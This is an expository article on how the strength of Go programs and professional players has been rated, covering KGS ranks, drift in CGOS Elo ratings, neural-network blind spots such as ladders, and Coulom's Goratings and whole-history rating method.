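Most of the highest ranks came from fast games, which suit programs. In a slower game, a person can move quickly in easy positions and save time for hard ones. At ten or fifteen seconds a move, people can't do this, and they make blunders they would otherwise avoid. Many Faces of Go ran on the same hardware under two accounts, one with 30 minutes for the whole game and one with ten seconds a move. A poster in yoyoma's 2010 thread noted that the average time per move was similar, yet the program did better against people in the ten-second games.

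The size of the effect is less certain. In August 2010 the fast Zen account was about halfway between 3 and 4 dan, while the slow one was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. That is a gap of two and a half ranks, or more than 500 Elo points by the KGS formula. The slow account may have had weaker hardware, as it did by 2012. In 2011 Zen19D's description listed 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for longer ones, a gap of one rank, and yoyoma also put the usual loss at about one stone. The slow account Zen19S reached 5 dan seven months after Zen19D did.

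Even the slow games on KGS were short by tournament standards. A commenter on the 2012 blog post guessed that Zen would play like a European 3 dan with an hour and a half per side. The blogger answered that Zen19S was a solid 5 dan with 20 minutes plus overtime, and doubted that more time would make it several stones weaker. The disagreement was partly about the scales. The blogger had assumed that a KGS dan rank was at least as strong as a European one, but withdrew the assumption after a European 3 dan disagreed.

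The even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut fit the lower estimate fairly well. They put Crazy Stone and Zen at 4 or 5 dan on the European scale, when their usual KGS rank was 6 dan. This difference of one or two grades comes from very few games, but it matters for any chart that treats the scales as one. computer-go.info does so for all but Korean grades, though it acknowledges that national and server ranks differ considerably.

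### Opponents who learn, and opponents who choose

A KGS rank measures a program against people who mostly do not prepare for it. Someone who finds a weakness can use it again, and one poster in *Pros making progress against AI* (Fairbairn, 2017) said it was well known that people get stronger against a program they play often, and that many KGS accounts had inflated ranks from beating bots. This inflation partly hides the program's weakness, because if the people who beat it rise in rank, its losses to them count as losses to stronger players and lower its own rank less.

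It is hard to establish how much people learn. Fairbairn had reported that young Japanese professionals won 18 of their first 102 games against a later version of Zen, and that they were winning more often after a bad start. Another poster split the games of each player who had played at least twice into an earlier and a later half. The professionals won 8 of 59 games in the first halves and 11 of 51 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. By October Zen had apparently won 100 games in a row, quite possibly with a stronger version.

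A bet by John Tromp, a researcher and amateur of about 1 or 2 dan, allows another comparison between KGS ranks and serious play. In 1997 he wagered that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. In 2010 he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0, the same year it held 1 dan on KGS. In a rematch in January 2012 he lost 3–1 to Zen, which was then 5 dan. By the KGS formula, a 5 dan beats a 2 dan 98% of the time and has an 8% chance of losing at least one of four games. But if Tromp's grade was European, and KGS 5 dan equals European 3 dan, the gap was one or two grades and 3–1 is an ordinary score.

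KGS does not assign opponents. By 2016 people were racing to click on Zen's game offers, and weak players usually got there first because they far outnumbered strong ones. Zen19X was 45th on the server's list of its top 100 players when it reached 7 dan, so few accounts could have given it an even game. Its rank therefore depended heavily on the server's assumption that one handicap stone equals one rank.

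Human players also had little reason to try hard. *Zen19K 8d* (2016) describes a strong player who took a two-stone handicap against Zen, placed his first two moves deep in the corners, where they are nearly useless, and lost. He may have been experimenting or trying to cancel out the handicap. The server counts such games the same way as any others.

### Hardware and account settings

Zen's accounts ran on hardware ranging from a small cluster to a server with four graphics cards, and a rank earned on one machine does not carry over to another. A poster in yoyoma's thread guessed that ten times the computing power would add a stone or two. When the AlphaGo paper appeared, yoyoma thought the copies of Zen and Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tests were probably about 5 dan on the hardware used, one rank below the paper's figure. The differences in both guesses are large compared with the one-rank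 steps that people were celebrating.

A program's settings can affect its rank even on identical hardware. In September 2016, Zen's team opened the account Zen19K2 with the same software and machine as Zen19K. The only stated difference was that the new account gave at most three handicap stones instead of four. It reached 9 dan, while Zen19K had been at 8 dan since July. The handicap limit could explain this, because programs of this kind play poorly when they start far behind. But Zen19K had also received a new network for judging positions in August, and its rank still included games from before that, while the new account had no earlier games.

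### Recalibrations

KGS ranks have no fixed link to any national system. The server sets the zero point of its scale by holding steady the average rank of a group of players called anchors. Administrators replace anchors who stop playing or start improving, and each replacement can shift everybody's rank a little. KGS once published the list of anchors, but now keeps it secret because the anchors began playing fewer rated games and saving them for days when they were in good form.

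Some rank shifts were large. One player in *Historic changes in KGS ranks* (2016) recalled going from 7 kyu to 4 kyu overnight in late September 2006 and seeing a smaller adjustment a few years later. The thread's opening post describes a temporary rise in all ranks in 2008, although its writer did not remember it. In August or September 2018, a poster in *KGS Ranking adjustment?* (2018) saw a jump of about half a rank, which is over 100 Elo points for a dan player. Some of these shifts happened by accident when anchors quit or became erratic, and they disappeared after an administrator chose new anchors.

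The biggest reported shifts fall outside 2009 to 2016, so they probably did not produce Zen's rise from 1 dan to 9 dan, though slow drift is harder to rule out. Later in the 2018 thread, shimari65, who was then adjusting the system, wrote that the ranks were "pretty far off" and had not had proper anchors for a very long time. The plan was to move them gradually towards the ranks of the American Go Association, which had records of in-person games for hundreds of people. Comparing an old program's KGS rank with one from after these changes therefore requires a correction that nobody seems to have published.

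### The ceiling at 9 dan

KGS displays no rank above 9 dan. Zen19K2's rating graph was past 10 dan in September 2016, when the account was fourth on the list of top players and winning about 90% of its games. With k = 1.30, a 90% score puts a program 1.7 ranks above the level at which its games would be even. That estimate depends on k being right for the strongest players, for whom KGS has the fewest games to check it against. If k were 2.0 for those players, the gap would be only 1.1 ranks.

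The account beat several European professionals, but these were fast games, and it also lost to at least one anonymous guest. A much stronger program, such as the AlphaGo version that won 60 games as Master, would have had the same 9 dan rank.

### The KGS computer tournaments

KGS also hosted regular tournaments between programs, which produced placings but no ratings. The one on 6 February 2011 had 16 rounds, and each program had 14 minutes per game, then had to play 25 moves a minute. *Sixty-eighth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2011) records 14 wins for Zen, 13 for Erica and 12 for Pachi. Zen also won KGS's *2nd 2011 SLOW bot tournament* (2011), which gave each program three hours for the whole game.

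From 2010 to 2017 the organisers awarded 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 points for the first five places in each tournament and added them up over the year. *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* lists Many Faces of Go as the champion of 2010, a trial half-year, and Zen as the champion of every year after that. The totals do not measure how far apart the programs were, because a winner got eight points whether it finished one game ahead or ten, and programs that entered every month had more chances to score.

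Anyone could fit Elo ratings to the tournament results, but after 16 games a program's rating is still uncertain by nearly 200 points either way. Connecting such ratings to the human scale would be awkward, because many entrants never played rated games against people. Crazy Stone, Valkyria and Erica, which finished second, third and fourth in the tournament with pachi2, had no KGS rank.

Technical faults also affected the placings. In *Hundred and twenty-ninth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), Zen19X won the tournament despite faults in two rounds. It stopped responding with four and a half minutes left on its clock and lost on time to Leela. In the next round it joined its game but did not move until the organiser disconnected it from the server.

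After reaching 9 dan, Zen stopped playing people on KGS, at least for a time, but it kept entering the tournaments. Posters in *Zen19K 8d* said that its team had learned what it needed about that version and that the next one was already playing on CGOS. KGS remains a server for people, with rated games, lectures and an online Go class, and its ranks mainly help them find suitable opponents and handicaps.

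## CGOS: Elo ratings from games between programs only

CGOS, the Computer Go Server, pairs programs automatically over the internet and calculates Elo ratings from their games. Only programs can play. This avoids some of the problems with KGS ranks, since nobody chooses an opponent or experiments with silly openings. But the ratings have no direct link to human strength, and the pool keeps changing because programmers disconnect old programs once they have better ones. By January 2021 the rating for a given strength had fallen by about 450 points, and the programmers who investigated could neither fully explain the fall nor correct it.

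### How the server produces a rating

Don Dailey wrote the original CGOS server. Hiroshi Yamashita, who also wrote the Go program Aya, runs the current one. In each round, the server pairs the connected programs and waits for the games to finish before pairing them again. Satorian, in *CGOS Bot Operators Community*, gives the 2017 time limit on the full-sized board as 15 minutes sudden death, which means a program that uses up its 15 minutes loses, whatever the position.

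The server also scores games automatically. It treats every stone left on the board as alive, so a program has to capture dead stones before it passes. Some programs normally skip this, so their operators have to switch on a special mode. The code for CGOS includes a ban list for accounts that leave dead stones on the board or run out of time too often.

GNU Go supplies the zero point, with a fixed rating of 1800 on both board sizes. The copy that Yamashita uses is version 3.7.10 at level 10, in the 32-bit build, because the 64-bit build has problems. Other programs on the standings page normally have a running rating, which the server updates after each game:

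new rating = old rating + K × (S − P)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and P is the chance of winning calculated with the Elo formula before the game. On the current server, a new program starts at the average rating of the active programs. K starts high so that the program's rating can change quickly. According to Mark, who tested an MCTS program on the earlier server, K then falls to 3 over 200 to 300 games.

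With K at 3, a win against an equal opponent earns 1.5 points. A program whose rating is 100 points too low gains only about 0.4 points per game on average, so halving the error takes about 160 games. That is more than three days of play if both sides use their full 15 minutes in every game. Mark noticed that after some 200 games, a program's rating still depended heavily on how well it had done early on.

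A separate page lists BayesElo ratings for programs with at least 100 games. BayesElo fits all the results at once, so a program's early games count no more than its late ones.

A rating on either list belongs to an account, meaning one program with particular settings on a particular machine. In Satorian's thread an operator called kris reported results for three set-ups of the program Leela 0.10, which differ in hardware and in playouts (single passes of the tree search) per move. A newer version on another operator's faster machine scored higher still:

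| Version | Hardware | Playouts per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 0.10 | One processor thread, no graphics card | 10,000 | 2811 |
| Leela 0.10 | Four threads, GTX 750 Ti | 50,000 | 3063 |
| Leela 0.10 | Eight threads, GTX 1070 | 100,000 | 3314 |
| Leela 0.10.5 | 16 threads, GTX 1080 Ti | – | 3764 |

The name "Leela" could refer to an entry rated anywhere within a 950-point range. In a reply to folkert (2023), *ratings list*, an Australian 3 dan called the CGOS list frustrating because it gives so little information about each entry's software and hardware.

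### Two boards, two lists

The server keeps separate lists for 9 by 9 and 19 by 19. GNU Go is rated 1800 on both, but it is not necessarily equally strong on both boards, so a 3000 rating on one list is not equivalent to 3000 on the other. The lists also cover different ranges of ratings. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) puts the distance from random play to the best program on the 9 by 9 list at roughly 2,200 points. On the 19 by 19 list, the top program in January 2021 was 2,962 points above GNU Go, not counting the distance between GNU Go and random play.

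In *Leela Zero on 9x9* (April 2018), Pascutto announced that Leela Zero, his open-source neural-network program, had reached the top of the CGOS 9x9 list. One user had trained the network over three months on a single graphics card, using 3.2 million self-play games. Judging by the BayesElo list, another program may have been very close in strength. Yamashita commented in 2020 that improvement on 9x9 looked very hard.

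Draws complicate ratings at the top of the small-board list. A poster in *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9* (2020) looked for improvements in a CGOS game that the program Rn won against KataGo, another neural-network program, and found lines that led to a draw. The Elo formula treats two programs that always draw with each other as equal, even if one is far better at punishing mistakes.

### Breaks in the record

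CGOS was closed from 2012 to 2015. Yamashita lists a time limit of 20 minutes on the full-sized board before the closure and 15 minutes after it. The shorter limit probably made MCTS programs slightly weaker, since they search for as long as they have time. It didn't weaken the anchor, GNU Go, which does about the same amount of work at a fixed level under either limit.

On the small board, komi went from 7.5 to 7.0. A game in which Black finishes exactly seven points ahead before komi used to be a win for White and is now a draw. Two unchanged programs could therefore get different ratings before and after the closure.

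GNU Go's fixed rating connects the rating scales of the two periods, which matters for any graph of the highest rating by year. It connects them poorly for strong programs, because they beat GNU Go almost every time.

### A stronger program with a lower rating

In early January 2021, Coulom (2021) reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot* that Crazy Stone, now using a much stronger network, was winning almost 100% of its games against the version from three years earlier but had a lower rating. The BayesElo list seemed to have drifted too, so slow updating of the running ratings could not fully explain the drift.

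Coulom first suspected games that strong programs lost to weak ones on time. A few such losses can greatly reduce a program's measured lead. Suppose a program would win 999 games in 1,000 against a weak opponent, which is a lead of 1,200 points, but also loses one game in 100 on time. Its score can't exceed 99%, so its measured lead can't exceed 798 points. The program Rn had such a fault. A bug made it run out of time if it computed during its opponent's turn, so Satorian had to stop it from doing so.

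Yamashita agreed, and was even more suspicious of games between copies of the same program, such as one using 400 playouts a move against one using 800. There were too many games between copies of Leela Zero and, more recently, of KataGo. He recalculated the BayesElo list without these games. The table follows one unchanged account, ELFv2, which runs a network from Facebook's ELF OpenGo project inside Leela Zero's software at 800 playouts a move.

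| Games included | Number of games | ELFv2 | Highest-rated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 731,369 | 3686 | 4762 |
| Without losses on time | 721,122 | 4005 | 5245 |
| Also without games between relatives | 592,249 | 3855 | 4958 |

Only 1.4% of the games were lost on time, but removing them increased the rating gaps from GNU Go to ELFv2 and to the top program by about a sixth. Removing games between related programs then reversed part of that increase. Yamashita had expected the top rating to end up below the original, but it remained above it.

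Yamashita identified related programs roughly, by matching fragments of account names, so that ELF and Leela Zero counted as one family. None of his fragments matched the name black_hole, so any games between versions of that program were kept. A version of black_hole ranked first on both of the reduced lists.

Both recalculated lists still put the old Crazy Stone above the new one, which Coulom called "really completely wrong". Losses on time had distorted the ratings but did not explain the drift.

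### The same network, three years apart

To test this, Coulom tried to reconnect the old program, CrazyStone-18.04, but its code depended on TensorFlow, a software library he no longer used, and getting it to compile again was too much trouble. Instead he connected CrazyStone-57-TiV, which ran an early network on his current code. He expected it to be stronger than CrazyStone-18.04 but predicted that it would get a much lower rating.

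The new entry was rated 3618 and the old one 4065. Coulom checked and found that both used the same network and the same hardware. Some technical settings and the handling of the clock may have changed, but he expected the two to be almost equally strong. Taken literally, the 447-point gap gives the older entry a 93% chance of beating the newer one.

Coulom's explanation was that most of the old Monte Carlo programs had disappeared from the server. They had connected GNU Go to the neural-network programs, because they easily beat the first and easily lost to the second. Suppose a Monte Carlo program beats GNU Go 98% of the time, and a neural program beats the Monte Carlo program 98% of the time. Each win rate corresponds to a gap of 676 points, so with GNU Go at 1800, the neural program is rated 1800 + 676 + 676 = 3152. To get the same rating from games against GNU Go alone, it could lose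 only about one game in 2,400. If it lost one game in 200 by accident, its rating would be 2720, or 432 points lower, with no change in strength.

The proof in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* uses the same idea, starting from a pool in which a single chain of games connects any two players. The final rating gap between two players is then the sum of the gaps along the chain, so a different chain gives a different answer unless A's margin over C always equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The paper also proves that exactly one set of final ratings exists if the players' strengths and the frequency of each pairing stay fixed, but the pairings on CGOS had not stayed fixed.

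A poster called uurtamo, in *CGOS source on github*, pointed out that a program can climb only slowly when it has just GNU Go and its peers to play. Each further step up requires it to halve its rate of losses to GNU Go. uurtamo suggested removing GNU Go, which would eliminate a nearly useless link, but the scale would then need another anchor.

Yamashita suspected a different gap in the games linking programs. He divided the server's recent history into the eras of Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero. The old Crazy Stone's rating may have depended on games against a strong version of Zen that no longer played on the server.

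He had seen something similar in shogi (Japanese chess), where women professionals mostly play each other. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest of them, had won 65% of 523 games against women and 18% of 163 games against men. Her rating from all these games was 1578. Without the games against women it was 1286, or 292 points lower. An 18% score corresponds to a rating about 263 points below the opponents'. If the men's ratings stayed the same, a rating of 1578 would therefore make her a slight favourite against men who had beaten her more than four times out of five.

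Both explanations fit the drift, and both could be true. Nobody in the thread tested them by refitting the old results without the Monte Carlo programs or without Zen to see whether the old Crazy Stone's rating fell.

### The merged account

Coulom suggested treating the two Crazy Stone entries as one player, which would tie the old games to the new ones. Yamashita renamed the newer account and reran BayesElo:

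| Program | Before the merger | After |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyStone-18.04 (old) | 4065 | 3778 |
| CrazyStone-57-TiV (same network, connected in 2021) | 3618 | 3778 |
| CrazyStone-81b-TiV (a newer network) | 4032 | 4051 |
| Zen-15.7-3c1g (old) | 3999 | 3968 |

The merged account's rating necessarily fell between its two earlier ratings. Zen moved by only 50 points relative to the newest Crazy Stone, although a merger that repaired the scale should have lowered the other old programs by several hundred points relative to the new ones. One shared player's games could not outweigh all the others, so BayesElo gave that player a compromise rating and barely changed the other ratings.

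Yamashita thought the drift looked fixed, though less so for other programs. Coulom thought the merger had fixed nothing and advised against changing the official ratings. He concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data" and that there was no easy fix.

### Two official ratings for one program

The running ratings on CGOS had drifted separately from the BayesElo ratings. At one point, ELFv2 had official ratings of 3102 on the standings page and 3670 on the BayesElo list, a difference of 568 points.

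Yamashita attributes the 568-point gap to the way new programs enter. Suppose ELFv2 is alone at the top with 3600 points, and someone connects a KataGo whose correct rating is 4000. KataGo starts lower and takes points from ELFv2 as it climbs. ELFv2 drops to about 3550 and KataGo settles at about 3950. The difference of 400 points is right, but both ratings are 50 points too low, and the same thing happens when the next strong program enters. Twelve such steps would be enough to produce the 568-point gap.

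To remedy this, Yamashita fixed ELFv2 at 3670 on the standings page as a second anchor, far above GNU Go. He also temporarily fixed some other old programs at their BayesElo ratings. This stops newcomers from taking points from those programs, but it copies the BayesElo list's errors into the running ratings. If he had used the value from his list that excludes losses on time, ELFv2's anchor rating would have been 335 points higher.

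Games against GNU Go can hardly show which rating is right. ELFv2 should lose to GNU Go once in 1,800 games if its rating is 3102, and once in 325,000 if it is 4005. Ruling out even the lower rating would take about 5,400 straight wins, with no crashes or losses on time.

### Ladders

Missing opponents matter only because the margins between Go programs are not additive. David Wu, who wrote KataGo, gave two reasons for this in the thread, the more important being the ladder.

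In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it with every move. The chase fails if it runs into another stone of the fleeing side, which may be at the far end of the board. A beginner can work out the outcome by following the diagonal, but a neural network has to predict it without playing the moves. The network easily detects the threat to capture, but one distant stone can reverse the outcome.

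The tree search can correct the network's errors about ladders, but this takes extra computation. If the network underrates a ladder that works, the search may hardly explore it. If the network overrates a ladder that fails, the search needs thousands of playouts to correct the error, and has to repeat this in every branch where the ladder appears.

Wu found the weakness in Leela Zero, ELF, MiniGo and SAI, all of which copied AlphaZero's method of learning from self-play without expert knowledge. Another poster, Darren Cook, doubted this. He argued that a 20-layer network should be able to pass information across the whole board, and that if it couldn't, people would have heard about these programs losing lots of games to ladders.

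Wu answered that the damage from misread ladders depends on the number of playouts. With tens of thousands per move, the search solves most ladders that matter, and he guessed the remaining loss at 20 to 50 Elo points. Many programs on CGOS use only 200 or 800. They still play most of the game at or above the standard of top professionals, but sometimes lose because of a ladder. Wu attached a game in which Leela Zero, with 2,000 playouts per move and a network close to its latest, misjudged a ladder, played it out and lost immediately.

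More self-play doesn't easily fix this, because a network that can't read ladders misdirects the search it learns from. KataGo and the first AlphaGo avoid much of the problem because ordinary code works out whether each ladder succeeds and gives the network the result.

Coulom left a version of Crazy Stone running on CGOS, using a small machine's processor and just 15 playouts a move. It twice beat a Leela Zero account with 400 playouts, both times through very similar ladders in the opening. He thought that a blind spot this large in such a strong program probably compresses the ratings, because weak programs win games that they would not win on general strength.

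The rating of a program that reads ladders poorly therefore depends on how many of its opponents can exploit the weakness. Suppose programs A and C read ladders well and B does not. Ladders affect A's margin over B and B's margin over C, but not A's margin over C, so the first two margins do not add up to the third.

### The flying dagger

Wu's other example is the flying dagger joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It combines ladders with races to capture. Wu considered it the most complicated joseki in common use, with at least five or six enormous blind spots for programs trained by self-play.

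Programs strongly prefer some variations of the sequence over others. In some pairings, perhaps 30% of games enter it, and the two programs' preferences happen to lead every time to a position that one of them misjudges. In a CGOS game between KataGo and Leela Zero, Leela Zero made a big mistake at move 34 because it underrated the reply and then missed the move that followed. The Leela Zero networks of the time kept choosing this line and making this mistake.

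If two programs are otherwise equal, but one loses every game in which the corner sequence appears, and it appears in 30% of their games, that program scores 35%, a deficit of 108 Elo points. The deficit disappears against an opponent that plays another variation.

Adding randomness to the opening moves doesn't reliably help. The program often scores its favoured move so far above the alternatives that moderate randomness doesn't change its choice, or only delays the trap. The sequence came up too rarely in self-play for KataGo's network to learn it. KataGo improved after Wu started some of its training games from externally supplied positions, so that it trained on the sequence.

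uurtamo objected that nobody should adjust a rating system to suit the eccentricities of its players. Dan Schmidt, another poster, replied that a rating system exists to predict results, which one number per player can't do when programs beat each other in a cycle. Both have a point. Leela Zero's losses in the joseki are real losses. But a programmer who wants to know whether a new network is generally stronger learns little from the same lost game played 50 times.

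### Proposed remedies

Wu suggested taking a large sample of positions from professional games, at around move 20, and having programs play each position twice, once with each colour. Prepared openings like these are common in computer chess. They would remove most of the distortion from the flying dagger, since few games would start in it, but would not help with ladders, which can appear at any time. They would also change what the ratings measure, because a program's own opening play would no longer count, so the new ratings would not continue the old series. Wu regarded openings as the smaller problem. Yamashita found the proposal interesting and said he would think about a separate server for it.

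**Long-running reference programs.** Wu thought it more important to have a variety of programs that stay connected for years. By playing both older and newer generations, they would supply the links whose loss probably caused the drift. They need to vary so that the pool doesn't share their blind spots. Such programs are hard to maintain. GNU Go needs a particular build, and Coulom could not easily revive his own program after three years. The 15-playout Crazy Stone needed so little computation that he could leave it running, and he promised that it would stay.

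**Multi-dimensional ratings.** Coulom had long considered giving each program more than one number, and thought the CGOS results would be a good test. The model that Balduzzi and colleagues used for AlphaGo and Zen is of this kind, with a rating r and two further numbers, x and y, for each program:

log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

The numbers x and y place each program on a plane. The term in brackets is positive when B lies anticlockwise from A around the centre and negative when B lies clockwise. Three programs spaced evenly around a circle can therefore beat each other in a cycle even if their ratings r are equal, which plain Elo can't represent.

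For the seven AlphaGo versions and Zen, the model cut the total error in the predicted winning chances from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement comes from the larger number of adjustable values, since the model uses 24 of them for eight programs that form only 28 pairings.

*On the Limitations of Elo* drops r and keeps only the pair of numbers, here called u and v:

log-odds that A beats B = u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

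If every v is 1, this is the ordinary Elo model. If the v values are positive but unequal, the formula equals v_A × v_B × (u_A/v_A − u_B/v_B), so the ratio u/v ranks the players and v sets how strongly a difference in that ratio affects the result. A player with a small v has close to even results against everybody. With two numbers per player, the model reproduces all three results in the earlier three-player case, where Elo rates the wrong player highest.

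Either model could describe ladder-blind programs better than Elo does, but ratings would still drift between generations of programs that share few opponents, because neither model can make up for the missing games. A programmer who wants to know if a program has improved would also have to interpret two or three numbers instead of one.

**Equilibrium weighting.** Brian Lee, another poster, recommended a second method from Balduzzi and colleagues, called Nash averaging, which deals with duplicate programs. Lee imagined a rock-paper-scissors server with one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and two that always play scissors. Rock gets a higher Elo rating than it deserves because it has two easy opponents. The example fits CGOS, which had many versions of Leela Zero and KataGo.

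Nash averaging finds a mixture of programs that no other mixture can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the most evenly spread one. It then rates every program by its average log-odds against this mixture. In Lee's example, rock and paper each get a weight of one third and the two scissors programs get one sixth each, so the duplicate doesn't affect the ratings.

In the paper's example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. With one copy of each, their average log-odds are equal. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average 400 Elo points above A's, even though A almost always beats B. Nash averaging still rates them all equally.

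The method has drawbacks that would be serious on CGOS. In a pool without cycles it gives all the weight to the best program, so GNU Go's rating would depend only on its record against the current champion, which is probably all losses. Each new champion would change everyone's rating, which makes the method unsuitable for tracking progress over years. Small changes in the data can also make ratings jump. In another of the paper's examples, three programs' ratings stay equal while one program slowly gains an advantage, until the advantage passes a threshold and one of the others suddenly falls by about 260 Elo points.

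Researchers have kept working on the duplicate problem. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is defined only for two-player zero-sum games, and proposes another method that ignores copies. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests ranking methods by adding eight near-identical copies to a pool of eight programs and checking how well each method still orders the originals.

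### The server since 2021

Hobby programmers were still using CGOS in late 2023. One of them, folkert, was writing programs for the 9 by 9 list and wanted thousands of games for each version to get a precise rating. He estimated that this would take years on the server, so he wrote his own tournament software and looked for weak opponents to install at home.

Yamashita's code page describes the server as running and points to a newer version, *Computer Go Server* (zakki, 2022), a Python rewrite by another programmer. Its latest recorded change dates from 16 November 2025. Programs can now send their estimated chance of winning and the moves they expect, and spectators see both alongside the game. An administrator can also order a game between two named programs, which would help connect old and new generations of programs if someone still ran the old ones.

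## Goratings: Elo ratings for professionals

Rémi Coulom announced Goratings on a Go forum on 16 July 2015 (Rémi, 2015). The website ranks the world's professional players using results from Go4Go, a database of professional game records, and updates daily. The ratings are ordinary Elo points, which Coulom calculates with whole-history rating (WHR), his 2008 method for players whose strength changes.

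### A curve instead of a number

WHR gives a player a separate rating for every day on which they played, and these ratings form a curve. The Elo formula gives the probability of each result from the two players' ratings on that day, and a penalty makes sudden jumps in a curve improbable. Apart from a weak prior on each newcomer, the best set of curves is the one that maximises

sum over all games of ln P(result) − sum over consecutive playing days of (R₂ − R₁)² / (2 × w² × days between them)

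R₁ and R₂ are one player's ratings on two consecutive playing days, and w² sets how quickly strength can vary. The penalty treats strength as a random walk, equally likely to go up or down. With w² at 14, the value that worked best in Coulom's tests, the standard deviation of the change is 20 points over a month and about 70 over a year. A 100-point rise over three years is only 1.4 times less probable than no change at all, but within a month it is about 150,000 times less probable, so a good month barely changes the rating curve unless the results are overwhelming.

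Like BayesElo, the program works in repeated rounds, but it adjusts one player's whole curve at a time while keeping the opponents' ratings fixed. Adjusting one day at a time would be very slow, because the penalty ties ratings on neighbouring days so closely that neither can move far alone. Coulom ran the method on KGS's rated games from 2000 to October 2007, a set of 10.8 million games among 213,426 players. Running 200 rounds took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. A shortcut for new games readjusts only the two players involved, which takes less than a thousandth of a second.

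Later games also affect earlier ratings, so past ratings are never final. For example, Fan Hui, the European-based 2-dan professional who lost to AlphaGo, for years had no games listed on Goratings after April 2016, and his rating for August 2015 was 3034. In June 2026 he lost to a player rated 2996, and his rating for August 2015 fell to 3013. His old opponents' ratings moved by only a point or two, so nearly all of the drop came from that one loss.

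His page also allows a rough estimate of the w² that Goratings uses. The curve now falls by 71 points between April 2016 and June 2026, the drop at which the pull of the lost game equals the penalty. That implies a w² of about 8, while shorter stretches of his record suggest about 6. With either value, a player's strength can vary by roughly 50 points a year.

### How well the method predicts results

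Coulom tested WHR against five other methods on even games from KGS. He tuned each method on 726,648 games, then counted how often the higher-rated player won in 2,331,757 later ones:

| Method | Treatment of time | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Updates after each game | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Updates after each game, with an uncertainty for each player | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | Updates after each game, with an uncertainty for each player | 55.54% |
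| BayesElo | Fits all games, with fixed strengths | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | Fits all games, but older ones count less | 55.70% |
| WHR | Fits a curve for each player | 55.79% |

WHR predicted the winner correctly in about 15,700 more games than Elo did. Its lead over decayed history is 0.095 percentage points, just above the 0.091 that Coulom gives as the threshold for 95% confidence. Jhyn, a forum user, pointed out that the importance of such gains depends on the highest score possible. KGS arranges balanced games, and if the favourite's true chance were 57% in every game, even perfect ratings would predict only 57% of the winners.

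BayesElo predicted results better than all three game-by-game methods, even though it ignores changes in strength and many KGS players were improving beginners. Coulom supposed that experienced players had outweighed these beginners in the data. He also considered it a flaw of WHR that w², which sets how much ratings vary over time, is the same for every player. The model therefore gives a 15-year-old professional the same variability as a veteran.

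The test measures only how often the favourite wins, so it cannot show whether the Elo gaps between players are the right size. Doubling every gap would change the predicted winning chances but not the favourites, and the score would stay the same. In a later discussion, a forum user asked whether players with a predicted 70% chance really win 70% of the time. Coulom, posting as Rémi, answered that he optimises how often the better-rated player wins. Nobody in the discussion had checked the percentages for professionals.

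One small check compared a predicted win rate with actual results. In August 2015 emeraldemon (2015) calculated that Japan's Iyama Yuta, with 2472 points, should beat Yamashita Keigo, with 2368, in 64.5% of games. Another user found that Iyama had won 28 of their 46 games (61%), and 25 of 36 since 2012 (69%). These results fit the prediction, but 25 wins in 36 games would also fit a true chance anywhere from about 52% to 84%.

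### Missing games and separate pools

Go4Go collects game records, not complete results. According to its operator, it has nearly all games from the main stages of major tournaments but few from the preliminaries. Its coverage is therefore nearly complete for the strongest players but not for weaker ones.

The gaps were much larger for earlier decades. In August 2015 Coulom, again as Rémi (2015), published rating lists going back decades, and Fairbairn objected to the curve for Lee Changho, the dominant player of the 1990s. Lee won 78 games and lost 12 in 1990, but Go4Go had only 11 of those games, of which he had won six. At first the lists showed only Japanese players in the top three before 1988. After Go4Go added thousands of Korean games, mostly from the late 1980s and the 1990s, the Korean player Cho Hunhyeon appeared in first place as early as 1984.

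Players with very few games caused another problem. The original list for 1 January 2000 ranked Hyeon Mi-chin, a 2-dan professional, eighth in the world. Go4Go had seven of her games from 1997 to 2001, and she had won six. Only two of the seven were played before the list's date, and she had lost one of those. Coulom planned to rank players by the lower end of their uncertainty range, which would keep someone with a short, lucky record out of the top places.

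Even a long record can mislead if a player rarely meets outsiders. Iyama reached third place in late 2015 after 20 straight wins, nearly all in Japan. Go4Go's operator doubted the ranking, noting that Iyama had won only 12 of 33 games against the rest of the top 20. Another user listed both players' ratings for each of those games, which together imply 15.1 expected wins. A shortfall of three wins or more would happen by chance about one time in six, so the record does not show that Iyama was overrated. The test is lenient, though, because WHR had already used the same games to set the ratings.

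A later thread, *Iyama's world ranking*, calculated his rating from only his 17 games against Chinese and Korean players since January 2018. The result was 3339 points instead of 3470, which put him in 98th place. With 17 games the standard error is about 90 points, so this doesn't settle the matter either. WHR ignores nationality and cannot make up for unplayed international games.

Some professionals criticized the list. After his 2017 match against AlphaGo, the Chinese champion Ke Jie was second with 3621 points, behind Park Junghwan of South Korea with 3670. Li reports in *Chinese Go Grandmaster Ke Jie* that Ke called the list "unreliable and pointless" and said he had been calling it that for a year.

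### The change of zero point

Park led the first list in July 2015 with 2,680 points. By November, Fan Hui had a rating of 2,908, which DeepMind used to anchor AlphaGo's scale. If both ratings were on the same scale, Fan Hui would be a 79% favourite against Park, the world's top-rated player.

In fact the whole scale had moved. The ratings that the forum user collected for Iyama's games towards the end of 2015 show by how much:

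| Player | Rating in July 2015 | Rating on the new scale, with its date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Junghwan | 2680 | 3571 (December 2014) | 891 |
| Ke Jie | 2665 | 3581 (March 2015) | 916 |
| Lee Sedol | 2590 | 3506 (August 2014) | 916 |
| Kim Jiseok | 2590 | 3476 (March 2015) | 886 |
| Chen Yaoye | 2570 | 3480 (January 2015) | 910 |
| Mi Yuting | 2544 | 3476 (March 2015) | 932 |
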